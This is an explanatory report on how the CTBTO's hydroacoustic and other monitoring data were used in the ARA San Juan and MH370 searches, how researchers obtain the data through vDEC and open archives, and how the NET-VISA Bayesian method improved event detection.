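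The successful seabed search began in early September 2018, more than nine months after the CTBTO had supplied an estimated location for the submarine. Argentina had hired Ocean Infinity, a seabed survey company, for $7.5 million. The company agreed to search for at least 60 days and would be paid only if it found the submarine, according to GeoGarage (2018). It probably would not have accepted those terms without a good idea of where to look, and the CTBTO's estimate was one of the main clues.

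Even then the search took two months. Ocean Infinity's ship searched two areas, then returned to the first to inspect the twenty-fourth object on its list with a remotely operated vehicle. The object was identified as the San Juan on 17 November 2018, a year and two days after the loss. It lay in a ravine at a depth of 920 metres, according to Deep Ocean Search (2018), a company that supplied a sonar analyst and surveyors.

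Most of the year went by before suitable equipment was in use, and better acoustics would have shortened the search by only weeks. If the sound was the hull collapsing, the crew were dead before it reached the first hydrophone, and faster analysis in Vienna would not have saved them. Faster analysis could have spared the families several days of false hope and the searchers much effort in the wrong places.

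### Political effect in Argentina

Argentina ratified the test-ban treaty in 1998, nineteen years before the accident, so the CTBTO's help cannot have persuaded it to join. At most, that help could have made Argentina more willing to fund the organisation, host its stations or defend it.

There is some sign that the help with the San Juan earned the treaty goodwill in Argentina. In a statement on the treaty, Argentina (2022) described that help as a full demonstration of the network's civil and scientific value. It also reported seven certified stations, a working radionuclide laboratory and one last station nearly complete. The government chose this example itself, four years after the event, which makes it better evidence than a routine expression of thanks. But the statement committed the government to nothing new, and the treaty text had already set Argentina's share of the network in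 1996. A proper test would compare Argentina's payments and the performance of its stations before and after 2017 with those of Chile, which also hosts IMS stations but had no such accident.

Argentina's praise is more striking because in 2005 it had objected to a continuous supply of data for tsunami warning. It objected for tactical reasons concerning the United States, and may never have doubted that the data were useful. Even so, by 2021 it was citing a civil use as a reason to value the network.

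Argentina needed the CTBTO's help to interpret the recordings. Any member could have found the signal on the afternoon of 15 November if it had known what to look for and had specialists able to find it. France and Britain have such specialists at their own data centres. Countries without them depend on the staff in Vienna, so for most members the organisation's expertise may be more useful than access to the raw data.

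The arrangement also had a diplomatic advantage. Ascension is a British territory, and Argentina and Britain dispute the Falkland Islands. Argentina could get the British station's recordings through Vienna without asking the British government for them.

Still, a government can hardly budget for this kind of benefit, because few countries have submarines and those that do don't expect to lose one. The help may also have done less for the CTBTO's public reputation than the size of the story would suggest. On the day of the announcement, El Marplatense wrongly reported that Grossi belonged to an organisation that carries out "nuclear tests".

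## Flight MH370: a search in which the data gave no answer

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing at 16:41 UTC on 7 March 2014, early on 8 March local time, with 239 people on board. Investigators concluded that it crashed in the southern Indian Ocean. The CTBTO had two working hydrophone stations in that ocean, one off Cape Leeuwin in south-western Australia and one at Diego Garcia. Scientists have studied the recordings for more than ten years and still do not know whether either station picked up the crash.

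### An arc instead of a position

Air traffic controllers lost contact with the aircraft at 17:22 UTC, and radar last detected it an hour later near the northern tip of Sumatra. It flew on for about six hours. The only record of those hours comes from the aircraft's satellite terminal, which exchanged short automatic messages, known as handshakes, with a ground station in Perth. The messages did not include the aircraft's position. ATSB's *MH370* (2014), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes how investigators estimated the track from the timing and frequency of each transmission.

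The timing gives a distance. The radio signal travels from the ground station to the satellite, on to the aircraft, and back the same way. Investigators knew where the ground station and the satellite were, so they could subtract that part of the journey and the delays inside the equipment. In the time left over, *τ*, the signal covered the distance *d* between satellite and aircraft twice:

*d* = *c* × *τ* / 2

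Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a timing error of 10 microseconds changes the distance by only 1.5 kilometres. The points on the Earth's surface at a given distance from the satellite form a circle. The aircraft's speed and fuel ruled out most of the circle and left an arc. The signal's frequency depended on the aircraft's motion relative to the satellite, and it indicated that the aircraft had flown south.

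The last handshake came at 00:19:29 UTC on 8 March. ATSB considers the resulting "seventh arc", which is more than 3,000 kilometres long, to be where the fuel ran out. Allowing for errors and a possible glide, the wreck could lie anywhere in about 1.2 million square kilometres, according to ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017). That is about 36 times the area of the CTBTO's first ellipse for the San Juan.

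A single reliable bearing would have greatly reduced that area. Cape Leeuwin is about 1,600 kilometres from the arc, and at that distance an error of 0.75 degrees shifts the bearing line by only 21 kilometres. The search for the San Juan needed bearings from two stations, but here the arc could replace the second.

### What the CTBTO reported at the time

UN (2014) reports that on 10 March Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said infrasound stations might have detected an explosion in the air. The IDC checked and found no trace of the aircraft at any station within 5,000 kilometres, according to CTBTO's *IDC infrasound search for missing flight Malaysian Airlines MH370*. The nearest infrasound station was 1,700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, in the Cocos Islands, and the next were about 3,500 kilometres away. High-altitude winds near the equator are also too weak to carry infrasound well.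 The analysts had looked for an event near Malaysia and Vietnam, where search teams were then concentrating, so the result had no bearing on a crash in the southern Indian Ocean hours later.

Member states and their institutions also asked the organisation for data and technical help. In a statement of 14 March, CTBTO said that its processing had not located the aircraft, and Zerbo urged scientists in member states to study the recordings themselves. It added that hydroacoustic stations could "potentially" detect a large aircraft hitting the sea. But its examples of past detections were a cargo plane crash at Narita, Japan, in 2009 and the loss of two F-16s in Belgium in 2003, which infrasound stations had picked up from a few hundred kilometres away at most.

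Rediff's *UN agency on MH 370 mystery* (2014) reports that on 17 March a UN spokesman said the CTBTO had so far detected neither an explosion nor a crash. Two days later, Astro Awani's *MH370* (2014) described this as "new hope" for the rescue. It was no basis for hope, because the CTBTO could easily have missed a crash.

### How much sound a crash sends across an ocean

MH370 weighed roughly 176 tonnes with its tanks empty. If it hit the water at 490 knots (252 metres per second), its kinetic energy was

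½ × 176,000 × 252² ≈ 5.6 billion joules,

equal to about 1.3 tonnes of TNT. This is some 13 times the energy of the depth charge that the hydrophones picked up in the San Juan test. Nobody knows the real speed, and the energy depends on its square. Kadri (2024), in *Underwater acoustic analysis reveals unique pressure signals associated with aircraft crashes*, calculates 4 billion joules for a 200-tonne aircraft at 200 metres per second, but only 89 million, or 21 kilograms of TNT, at 30 metres per second.

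The comparison with the depth charge is misleading, though, because much of a crash's energy goes into breaking up the aircraft and throwing water aside. The sound the crash does produce starts at the surface, from where it does not easily reach the deep sound channel.

When sound reflects off the underside of the sea surface, its pressure reverses, so a peak becomes a trough. For a source just below the surface, the direct and reflected waves travel almost the same distance at shallow angles and nearly cancel. Compared with the same source far from any surface, the pressure is multiplied by

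*A* = 2 |sin(2π *z* sin *θ* / *λ*)|

where *z* is the depth of the source, *θ* the angle below the horizontal and *λ* the wavelength. Sound at 20 hertz has a wavelength of about 75 metres. For a source 5 metres deep, *A* at an angle of 10 degrees is 0.15, which leaves 2 per cent of the power. At a depth of 100 metres, the two waves reinforce each other and *A* is almost 2. The deeper source therefore sends nearly 190 times as much power in that direction. The deep sound channel traps only sound travelling at shallow angles, so a submarine hull that collapses hundreds of metres down is much easier to detect across an ocean than an aircraft hitting the surface.

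Duncan and Dall'Osto's *Long-range underwater acoustic detection of aircraft surface impacts* describes two ways in which sound from the surface can still enter the channel. A downward-sloping seabed can reflect sound travelling at a steep angle onto paths closer to horizontal, or the channel can come close to the surface, as it does in cold seas.

The seabed beneath a sound source can greatly affect whether distant hydrophones detect it. On the morning of the crash, two survey ships off north-western Australia were firing airguns, which release bursts of compressed air. The hydrophones at Diego Garcia detected shots from the ship above a continental slope in about 260 metres of water, but not from the ship above a fairly flat seabed in just over 1,000 metres.

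### The signal at Cape Leeuwin

The ATSB asked researchers at Curtin University in Perth to search underwater recordings for the sound of the crash. Alec Duncan and two colleagues found a signal on a recorder near Perth and again at Cape Leeuwin, where it arrived at 01:34:50 UTC from a bearing of 301.6 degrees, roughly north-west. They also ran an automatic search of the Cape Leeuwin data from 00:10 to 08:00 UTC. Most of the sounds it detected came from around Antarctica and were probably cracking ice. The signal at 01:34:50 was the only one from a northerly direction.

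The signal had reached the recorder near Perth 66 seconds earlier, which put the source about 5,000 kilometres from Cape Leeuwin, far beyond the arc. This distance was very uncertain, but a source on the arc would have made the difference in arrival times 17 seconds smaller. A check using two other sounds showed that the clocks agreed to within about three seconds.

The time did not fit either. To reach Cape Leeuwin when it did, sound from the arc would have had to start at 01:16, which was 25 minutes after the latest time the ATSB thought the aircraft could have hit the water. Wreckage imploding as it sank could explain a delay, and would have been deep enough to send sound into the channel, but it could not explain the distance. In its June 2014 report, the Curtin team considered a natural seismic event most likely. In five years of earlier data, Cape Leeuwin had recorded about one event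 a day on average from that direction, although most came on a single day.

In September the team recovered a third recorder, from Scott Reef off north-western Australia, that had probably picked up the same signal. The three arrival times moved the estimated source to near the geologically active Carlsberg Ridge, south-west of India. The signal also had a tail lasting at least 100 seconds, which suggested a geological event.

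Richard Stead of the US Los Alamos National Laboratory found another possible signal at Cape Leeuwin, which pointed to the southern part of the search area. But it overlapped with the sound of an Antarctic ice event, and loud repeating signals hid anything useful at Diego Garcia. Stead called the results "rather inconclusive". According to the ATSB, which reprints the Curtin reports and Stead's abstract, experts who reviewed the whole search decided that the acoustic work had added no useful new information.

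### New candidates from the same recordings

Usama Kadri, a mathematician at Cardiff University, has reached less settled conclusions. Kadri, Crivelli and colleagues (2017), in *Rewinding the waves*, tried to measure the distance to a source from a single station. In their model of an ocean of constant depth *h*, the higher frequencies of a sound arrive first. For the simplest wave pattern, the frequency received at time *t* after an impact at distance *r* is

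*f* = (*c* / 4*h*) / √(1 − (*r* / *ct*)²)

where *c* is now the speed of sound in water. Measuring the frequency at two moments gives two equations, which can be solved for the distance and the time of the impact. They tested the method on two earthquakes 2,360 and 5,600 kilometres from Cape Leeuwin and obtained 2,500 and 5,500 kilometres.

Kadri and colleagues then searched the recordings from 00:00 to 02:00 UTC on 8 March and found two weak signals that might be linked to MH370. One arrived at 01:34:40 from a bearing of 301.4 degrees, so it is almost certainly the signal that Curtin had found. They put its source about 1,900 kilometres away, while Curtin's first estimate was 5,000. Curtin's method is probably more reliable here, because it uses arrival times at separate recorders, while their single-station method depends on fine details of a weak signal. The other signal came from the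 south-west, and its source was more than 500 kilometres from the arc. The aircraft would have had to fly at over 3,300 kilometres per hour to get there in time.

Kadri (2019), in *Effect of sea-bottom elasticity on the propagation of acoustic–gravity waves*, considered sound that travels part of the way through the seabed, where it moves more than twice as fast as in water. On this basis, the north-western signal could have come from 1,900 to about 4,300 kilometres away, depending on the assumed route. Kadri also noted a 25-minute gap in the Diego Garcia data and raised the possibility of a crash north-east of Madagascar, far from the arc, but acknowledged no scientific evidence of an impact during the gap.

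The 2024 paper started instead with crashes at known locations. Kadri examined about 100 hours of CTBTO recordings covering ten aircraft crashes and the loss of the San Juan. The aircraft crashed between 2,200 and 4,700 kilometres from the stations, and Kadri reports signals for all ten.

Some of these matches are much better than others. An F-35 fighter that crashed off Japan in 2019 produced a sharp six-second signal at two sets of hydrophones near Wake Island, and other researchers had already studied the signal in detail. But the signal at Cape Leeuwin matched to a Lion Air flight came from the wrong direction and may belong to another event. Noise, possibly from airguns, distorted the signal that Kadri links to an AirAsia crash. The paper also reports a faint signal from Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. However, an earlier re-examination of data on that crash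 had found none, according to CNN's *Did device hear Flight 370 crash?* (2014).

Kadri estimates the probability that an unrelated sound would match a crash by chance at under 3 per cent with strict limits on time and bearing, and under 12 per cent with looser ones. Over ten crashes, a 3 per cent chance for each gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one false match, and a 12 per cent chance for each gives 72 per cent. A useful check would be to run the same search for invented crash times and count the matches.

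For MH370, the paper singles out one signal in the expected period, from a bearing of 306 degrees. The text gives its arrival time as 00:52, but a table gives 00:54:30. If the signal came from the crash, the aircraft must have stayed in the air without fuel for at least ten minutes after the last handshake. Another signal fits an impact on the arc at the moment of the handshake, but it is faint.

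| Arrival at Cape Leeuwin (UTC) | Bearing | Reported by | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:39:02 | 268° | Kadri, 2024 | Very faint |
| 00:50:00 | 235° | Kadri and colleagues, 2017 | Source over 500 km from the arc |
| 00:54:30 | 306° | Kadri, 2024 | At least ten more minutes of flight |
| 01:34:50 | 301–302° | Curtin, 2014; Kadri and colleagues, 2017 | Too late for a crash on the arc, probably seismic |

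The 2024 paper lists about twenty signals arriving at Cape Leeuwin between 00:38 and 00:56, many of them from the north-west. Curtin's automatic search of the same period had found none from that direction. The Curtin program accepted a sound only if the three hydrophones gave consistent timings and overlapping stretches of data gave nearly the same bearing. Many of Kadri's extra signals may therefore be too weak or irregular to locate.

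A year later, Kadri no longer presented a candidate signal. In *Unveiling Hydroacoustic Signatures of Aircraft Crashes*, a poster for a 2025 CTBTO conference, Kadri states that no signal at Cape Leeuwin or Diego Garcia fits the expected time and direction.

### Whether the silence means anything

Kadri and Duncan now agree that there is no convincing signal from the crash but disagree about what its absence means. In the 2024 paper, Kadri argued that a violent crash near the arc should have produced a detectable signal, at least at Cape Leeuwin, because the path there is short and almost free of obstacles. If no signal fits, investigators may need to reconsider when or where the aircraft crashed.

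Duncan and Dall'Osto consider detection much less likely. They compared MH370 with the F-35 and found that the fighter had crashed where conditions were unusually favourable for detection, with a suitable seabed slope and a sound channel close to the surface. In the direction of the north-western signal, the channel stays deep and there are few suitable slopes. They still think low-level seismic activity explains that signal better than the crash does.

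The difference matters a good deal. Take someone who is 90 per cent sure that the aircraft crashed near the arc, and assume that a crash anywhere else would have left no signal in the expected window. If Cape Leeuwin had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a crash near the arc, the lack of a signal should reduce that confidence to

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 31 per cent.

If the chance of detection was only 10 per cent, the confidence barely changes, falling to 89 per cent.

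Poor transmission seems the more likely explanation, because the evidence for the arc does not depend on sound. Debris from the aircraft reached islands in the Indian Ocean and the coast of Africa, and according to the ATSB, drift studies suggest the aircraft crashed near the arc at about 35 degrees south. Kadri's list of earlier crashes shows that hydrophones can sometimes detect an aircraft crash at long range, but it does not establish how often they would miss one in this part of the ocean.

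### A test with explosions or airguns

Kadri has proposed settling the question by setting off explosions or firing airguns along the arc, with about as much energy as the crash, and seeing what the CTBTO stations record, a test modelled on the depth charge off Argentina. In The Conversation, Kadri explains how to interpret the results. If the test sounds arrived about as strong as the 306-degree signal, searchers would have a reason to concentrate on that bearing. If they arrived much stronger at both stations, scientists should re-examine the recordings and perhaps the evidence for the arc itself. If Cape Leeuwin detected nothing, the lack of a detection there in 2014 would not be evidence against the arc.

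The tests would have to imitate a crash closely. A charge that explodes 30 metres down puts its energy straight into the water and, by the formula above, sends out far more sound at shallow angles than the same charge near the surface. A strong signal from it would therefore not show that a crash should have been audible. Airguns fired a few metres below the surface would be closer to a crash, though they would not reproduce an aircraft breaking up. The team would also have to repeat the test at many points, because a slope or ridge can make sound from one part of the arc much easier to detect than sound from another.

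A test would also show how well the present network could detect a future crash. The Crozet station, which was not working in 2014, could now record the sounds too. Kadri was still calling for the experiment in a 2025 poster.

### The seabed search

Australia, China and Malaysia searched more than 120,000 square kilometres of seabed before stopping in January 2017. Ocean Infinity, the company that later found the San Juan, searched again without success in 2018 and began another search in 2025. That search ended in January 2026, having found nothing, according to AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026).

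The company resumed the search on 6 December 2026, Schuler reports in *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370* (2026). It plans to work for 60 days in total, as weather allows, in a target area of 15,000 square kilometres. Its contract runs until 30 June 2027, and Malaysia will pay it $70 million only if it finds the wreck. About half of the area, 7,429 square kilometres, was still unsearched when Malaysia extended the contract in June, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026).

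The Malaysian government says technical assessments identified this area as the most likely location, but *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes* (Edwards, 2026) points out that the announcement gave no coordinates. If the company finds the wreck, scientists will know the direction and approximate travel time of any sound from the crash. They could then search the 2014 recordings for a much fainter signal.

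### Effects on the CTBTO's reputation

Headlines have often suggested more than the acoustic research supported. In June 2014 *Nature* ran a story that also appeared in *Scientific American* as *Hunt for Malaysian Airliner Bolstered by New Clue*. The story called the Curtin signal perhaps "the first promising lead in months", but also mentioned that it could have been a small earthquake. The Curtin report, completed later that month, concluded that a natural source was most likely.

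Ten years later, a Cardiff University press release, *Underwater signals generated by open sea airplane crashes could be key* (2024), announced Kadri's paper. It quotes Kadri as saying that a related signal could "almost pinpoint" the aircraft but, further down, that no signal was certain enough to justify a new search.

The CTBTO was more careful, saying only that its stations might detect a crash and leaving the interpretation to outside scientists. One of its specialists, Mark Prior, confirmed the arrival time of the Curtin signal. This approach let researchers check one another's work, and the organisation did not have to withdraw a claimed location. But stories about possible signals still mentioned the CTBTO, and people who suspected a cover-up could cite the gap in the data from Diego Garcia, an island with a military base.

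A more serious risk is that people take the failure to find MH370 as a sign that the network would miss a nuclear test. A one-kiloton explosion releases about 750 times as much energy as the crash, and an underwater explosion transmits that energy to the sea far better. The result at Cape Leeuwin is therefore almost no evidence of how well the network can verify the treaty. An official could explain this in a minute, but people are more likely to remember that the network did not find a large airliner.

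There is no clear evidence that the CTBTO lost any government's support over the case. Malaysia was already receiving tsunami data, so it had other reasons to value the network. The CTBTO had also promised little, which probably limited the disappointment. But the case does weaken the argument that governments should pay dues because the network can help with searches. A fair assessment of that argument includes MH370 as well as the San Juan, and the hydrophones will probably be more useful for finding a lost submarine than a lost aircraft.

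## Research access through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre

Some of the scientists who studied Fukushima, the San Juan and MH370 worked at universities and had no right to the CTBTO's recordings, because the treaty gives that right to states. Since 2011 researchers have been able to apply to the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), an online service through which the CTBTO supplies free data for approved projects.

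### From a scientific review to a data service

Oleson (2015), in *Beyond the bomb*, quotes Randy Bell, then director of the IDC, on an early concern that the data were for test monitoring and "shouldn't be used for anything else". The member states made an exception for organisations that the secretariat hired to help improve the network. The rules for these contractors date from the Commission's fourteenth session, years before vDEC existed, and are online as CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022). They allowed a contractor whatever data its task required. vDEC still operates under these rules, so a biologist who wants whale recordings formally becomes an unpaid CTBTO contractor.

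vDEC grew out of a review of the verification system that the secretariat began in 2008 with outside scientists, who presented their work at a conference in June 2009. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2010/461/CFSP* (2010), the first push came from the review's work on machine learning, because researchers in that field needed access to both the recordings and the CTBTO's own software. The secretariat was already setting up vDEC when the European Union adopted this decision in July 2010. The EU provided €5.28 million for four projects, one of which covered cooperation with scientists, including vDEC. The plan was that researchers would run test versions of the IDC's processing software and replace parts of it with their own.

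The EU continued to fund vDEC. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/699/CFSP* (2012) funded experts to help researchers use it, and the Council's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1837* (2015) supported its administration. vDEC began as a way to improve the detection of nuclear tests, but it also gave access to researchers studying whales, volcanoes and the climate.

### How an application works

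CTBTO's *vDec* explains how to apply for data. If a team of oceanographers wants two years of recordings from the Crozet hydrophones, for example, their university generally has to apply, because vDEC is open to organisations and not to individuals. The team fills in a web form and sends an email describing the project and what the data are for. IDC staff then check that the project is scientifically viable and fits the policy. CTBTO tells applicants to allow two to four weeks for a response.

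If an application is approved, all participants and the person legally responsible for the university sign a confidentiality contract. At most three people may request data under the contract, and the team must give their nationalities. The published conditions do not specify whether a university in a country outside the treaty can apply.

The team receives only the recordings it needs, limited to certain dates and places, and the CTBTO does not guarantee their quality. The researchers may use them only for the agreed purpose and may not pass them on or publish them in raw form. If they later need data from another station, the secretariat can propose an amendment to the contract. Access ends when the contract does. The policy also excludes some material, including event bulletins that apply the IDC's criteria for screening out natural events.

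Before publishing, the team sends the secretariat an advance copy. If the secretariat raises no objection within five working days, the paper counts as approved. CTBTO checks only whether the publication confines itself to scientific achievements, not whether the results are right. The authors add a disclaimer that the secretariat is not responsible for their views.

Meeting these rules takes little work for a team that knows which data it needs. Exploratory research is harder, because applicants have to specify the data before they have seen them. The rules also make results harder to check, because a reader who doubts a finding must get a contract before downloading the recordings and repeating the analysis.

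### Sixty users in thirteen countries

According to CTBTO, vDEC had 28 active contracts in December 2025, with 60 users in 13 countries. That is a small group for an archive covering roughly 30 years. The audience for CTBTO science is much larger, with a record of more than 2,100 participants at the organisation's Science and Technology conference in September 2025.

The figure is a snapshot, so it leaves out researchers whose projects have ended. It is hard to tell whether use is growing. CTBTO staff presented overviews of past contracts at conferences, but the abstracts of *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* (2018) and *CTBTO Virtual Data Exploitation Centre (VDEC) as a Way to Access Data* (Kusmierczyk-Michulec, Phiri and colleagues, 2023) don't give a total. CTBTO says that the range of scientific applications is increasing and that academic and research institutions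 signed several new contracts in 2025. If projects last a few years, several new contracts a year would be enough to keep the number steady, but not to make it grow quickly.

The EU funded vDEC partly because it gives opportunities to young scientists and to researchers in less developed countries. The total of 13 countries does not show how well it has done this.

### National Data Centres and open stations

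Scientists at a National Data Centre do not need vDEC, because they can look through every station's data without first proposing a project. They have this access only if their state has set it up. In 2010 the Council of the European Union counted 70 signatories without access to the data, and by late 2012 there were still 62.

Use of this route seems to be growing. Monthly downloads of recordings through one of the IDC's seismological data services rose from an average of 600 gigabytes in 2024 to 1.8 terabytes by the end of 2025. CTBTO reports this increase alongside the software it gives to National Data Centres, so those centres probably account for most of it.

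Some data are open to everyone because the host states publish them. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have released their hydroacoustic data since 2014 (Gibbons, 2022, *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System*). The data come from the hydrophones at Cape Leeuwin, Diego Garcia, Ascension and Wake Island, and the island seismometers at Tristan da Cunha. The recordings are available from IRIS, an American archive of seismological data, almost as soon as the stations make them.

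Data from the two other hydrophone stations, France's at Crozet and Chile's at the Juan Fernández Islands, are not openly available. A researcher repeating the San Juan calculation could download the Ascension recording in seconds but would need a contract for the one from Crozet. The open hydrophone data begin in December 2014, nine months after MH370 disappeared, so a study of long-term change that relies on them misses the network's early years.

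Gibbons suggests a partial workaround for these gaps. Every hydrophone station has a seismometer nearby whose data are open, and it can pick up underwater sound as the T-phase stations do. A researcher who sees a clear signal in the seismometer data knows that the closed hydrophone recording is worth applying for.

vDEC also supplies the hydrophones' current positions. Moored instruments drift, and the IDC keeps recalculating where they are. With two kilometres between hydrophones, an error of 20 metres in the position of one can turn a bearing by roughly half a degree, enough to matter in a search like the one for the San Juan.

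| | National Data Centre | vDEC | Open archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People authorised by a member state | Organisations with an approved project | Anyone |
| Which data | All stations | Recordings named in the contract | Stations whose hosts publish |
| How soon | Near real time | Archived data, after approval | Near real time at some stations |
| Passing on raw data | Subject to treaty confidentiality | Forbidden | Unrestricted |

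### What researchers do with the recordings

Gibbons shows how much an outsider can do with open data alone. North Korea carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test underground at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017. Gibbons used thirteen lines of code to download and plot the next ten minutes of recordings from Wake Island, about 4,300 kilometres away. The first seismic wave arrived after 7 minutes and 25 seconds. It appeared on the island's seismometer, as expected, but also on all six hydrophones, because the shaking seabed had sent a pressure wave up through the water.

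Free software written for infrasound then gave the wave's direction, about 300 degrees, which points back to the test site. It also gave the speed at which the wave seemed to cross the hydrophones, about 15 kilometres per second. Sound in water travels at only 1.5. The wave seemed so fast because it was rising almost vertically and reached all the hydrophones at nearly the same moment. For a wave that travels at speed *c* and arrives at an angle *i* from the vertical, the apparent speed along the horizontal is

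*v* = *c* / sin *i*

With *c* at 1.5 and *v* at 15, sin *i* is 0.1 and the angle is about 6 degrees. The apparent speed distinguishes a signal that came through the Earth from one that came through the ocean, but the steep arrival makes the direction less precise. Ocean sound takes up to 1.3 seconds to get from one hydrophone to the next, and this wave took at most 0.13 seconds, so the same timing error makes the error in direction ten times as large.

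Two minutes later, the three hydrophones north of the island recorded a fainter wave that had bounced off the Earth's core. The three southern hydrophones and the seismometer did not record it. Gibbons attributes the difference to unevenness inside the Earth that deflected the wave. Geophysicists use such signals to study the Earth's interior, and this one came from a nuclear test and was recorded by instruments designed to detect underwater explosions.

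Other research has needed data that were not openly available. In 2016, Metz and colleagues studied eruptions of Monowai, a submarine volcano in the south-west Pacific, and Gibbons cites their paper as an example of excellent science done through vDEC. Hydrophones are well suited to detecting such eruptions because the sound can cross an ocean, even though a deep volcano may erupt without any visible sign.

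Researchers have used recordings from the northern hydrophones at Diego Garcia to study whales. Blue whales sing at frequencies so low that the sound carries for hundreds of kilometres. Each population repeats its own song for years, so an unfamiliar song is evidence of an unidentified group, even if nobody has seen the animals. In 2020 Cerchio and colleagues described a new type of song from the Arabian Sea and the western Indian Ocean. By 2022 the northern hydrophones had been out of order for many years, so their recordings probably predate the open release. Song cannot fully replace sightings or genetic samples, because only males seem to sing and a quiet month may mean either that the whales have left or that they have stopped singing.

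Two decades of recordings could also show whether the ocean is getting noisier, for example because of shipping, but such changes are small. If noise rose by a tenth of a decibel a year, it would rise by one decibel in ten years. A hydrophone whose sensitivity drifted by one decibel over that time would show the same trend even if the noise had not changed. Ruling this out requires calibration, and specialists at the 2025 conference identified gaps in how well operators can calibrate IMS instruments where they are installed, according to CTBTO.

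Outside researchers may be able to add most in infrasound, because the technology is young. On 15 February 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and produced the largest signal the infrasound network had recorded. Pierrick Mialle, an infrasound specialist at the CTBTO, told Oleson that the staff soon suspected a meteor because the direction of the sound kept changing at the nearest stations, which meant that the source was moving, unlike an explosion on the ground. The sound went round the Earth more than once and was recorded three times in Alaska. It travelled at about 1,000 kilometres per hour and took some 40 hours per circuit.

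### NET-VISA and the return to verification

The CTBTO argues that opening the data to outsiders also improves its own work. Bell told Oleson that a biologist may be looking for a signal that the IDC discards as noise. If the biologist finds a better way to extract that signal, the IDC can use the same method to look for smaller explosions.

The best-documented improvement from outside is NET-VISA, a program that turns detections from many stations into a list of events. Computer scientists Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth developed it. Stations report signals without identifying their causes, so software has to group the signals that belong to the same earthquake or explosion and separate them from local noise. If it groups them wrongly, it creates false events and misses real ones. Analysts then have to delete the false events and search for the missing ones by hand. The analysts'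 bulletin for 2016 contained 37,091 events, about 100 a day, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2016* (2017).

NET-VISA treats this as a question of probability and looks for the set of events that best explains all the signals together. By Bayes' rule,

P(events | signals) ∝ P(events) × P(signals | events)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which reflects how often events of a given size occur in a given place. The second is the probability that the stations would have reported these signals if the events had happened. It depends on how sensitive each station is and how often it reports noise, both of which can be learned from past data. If a station should have detected an event but did not, that counts as evidence against the event.

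In a simplified example, four stations would each detect a certain earthquake 80 per cent of the time, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting an unrelated signal when the earthquake's signal would be expected. Each station with a matching signal multiplies the odds in favour of the earthquake by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, while each station without one multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. The prior odds are 1 to 100 for an active fault zone and 1 to 100,000 for a quiet region.

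| Stations with a matching signal | Probability, active fault zone | Probability, quiet region |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | over 99% | 40% |
| 3 of 4 | 90% | 1% |
| 2 of 4 | 10% | about 0.01% |

The real calculation also uses the direction and strength of each signal, and compares whole sets of events, because one signal cannot belong to two earthquakes.

The right-hand column shows a risk for test-ban monitoring. A state might well test a bomb where earthquakes are rare, and there the prior lowers the calculated probability that an event is real. Detections at more stations can overcome this, and matching signals at all six raise the probability in the quiet region above 99 per cent. For small explosions that only a few stations detect, the designers have to set a minimum rate of events for every part of the Earth, and analysts still have to look for events the program missed.

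NET-VISA took a long time to reach the analysts. In 2015 the secretariat extended it from seismic and hydroacoustic data to infrasound, and experts from member states judged the first results positive, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2015* (2016). A year later CTBTO reported that it built fewer false events and detected more real ones than the operational system, but gave no figures. Working Group B, the members' technical committee, did not agree until 2025, nine years after that report, that the analysts should start from NET-VISA's list instead of the old system's. Part of the reason for the delay may be that every signatory relies on the bulletin, so a change in how the IDC builds events affects the evidence they would all use to judge a suspected test.

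The conferences helped the CTBTO find such methods. After the 2009 conference it held them regularly, and the eighth, in 2025, had 111 talks and 526 electronic posters. The CTBTO says it follows promising ideas from the conferences through development and testing, including Bayesian methods for detecting events and cross-correlation, which compares a new recording with stored ones from the same place. Because aftershocks in a series resemble one another, cross-correlation helps analysts with long series, such as the one that overwhelmed them in December 2004.

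NET-VISA is good evidence that outside scientists can improve verification, but weaker evidence for Bell's argument, because its developers set out to detect seismic events better and did not adapt a method from a civil study. Kusmierczyk-Michulec and colleagues also say that civil research improves the monitoring algorithms, and someone who studies whale song or sea ice could plausibly help the IDC recognise those sounds. But a member state that asks what it has gained from vDEC would want an example of a method that came from such a study and that the IDC now uses.

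### Open data or contracts

The main argument for opening all the data concerns how people do research. Gibbons points out that with open data a user can find out in seconds whether a station recorded a given event. With vDEC the user has to apply for access first, so many people will never check. Open data also allow continuous processing, which can alert researchers to an eruption while it is happening. Anyone can also check a published result, which matters for disputed findings such as the possible signals from MH370.

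There is a real danger that researchers will misinterpret the data, and contracts do little to prevent it. The secretariat's five-day check does not assess whether an author has interpreted a signal correctly, and two of the teams that disagreed about MH370 had the same recordings. If more people had access to the data, they would probably make more mistakes but also correct them sooner.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold some data than others. A live feed from every station would show a government planning a test which stations were out of order and how noisy the rest were. Most governments can already see this because they have signed the treaty, but North Korea has not signed and cannot. Year-old recordings would be far less useful to such a government. Hydrophone data might also reveal something about naval activity, but Britain and the United States, which both operate nuclear submarines,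 have released their hydrophone recordings, so they evidently consider the risk acceptable at those stations.

The strongest reason to control access is that a host country could stop sending its station's data if the CTBTO published them against its wishes. Contracts let the organisation give researchers some data from every station without making hosts decide whether to allow publication. As a next step, the CTBTO could reasonably ask each host whether it may publish recordings after a delay, and keep vDEC for the stations whose hosts refuse.

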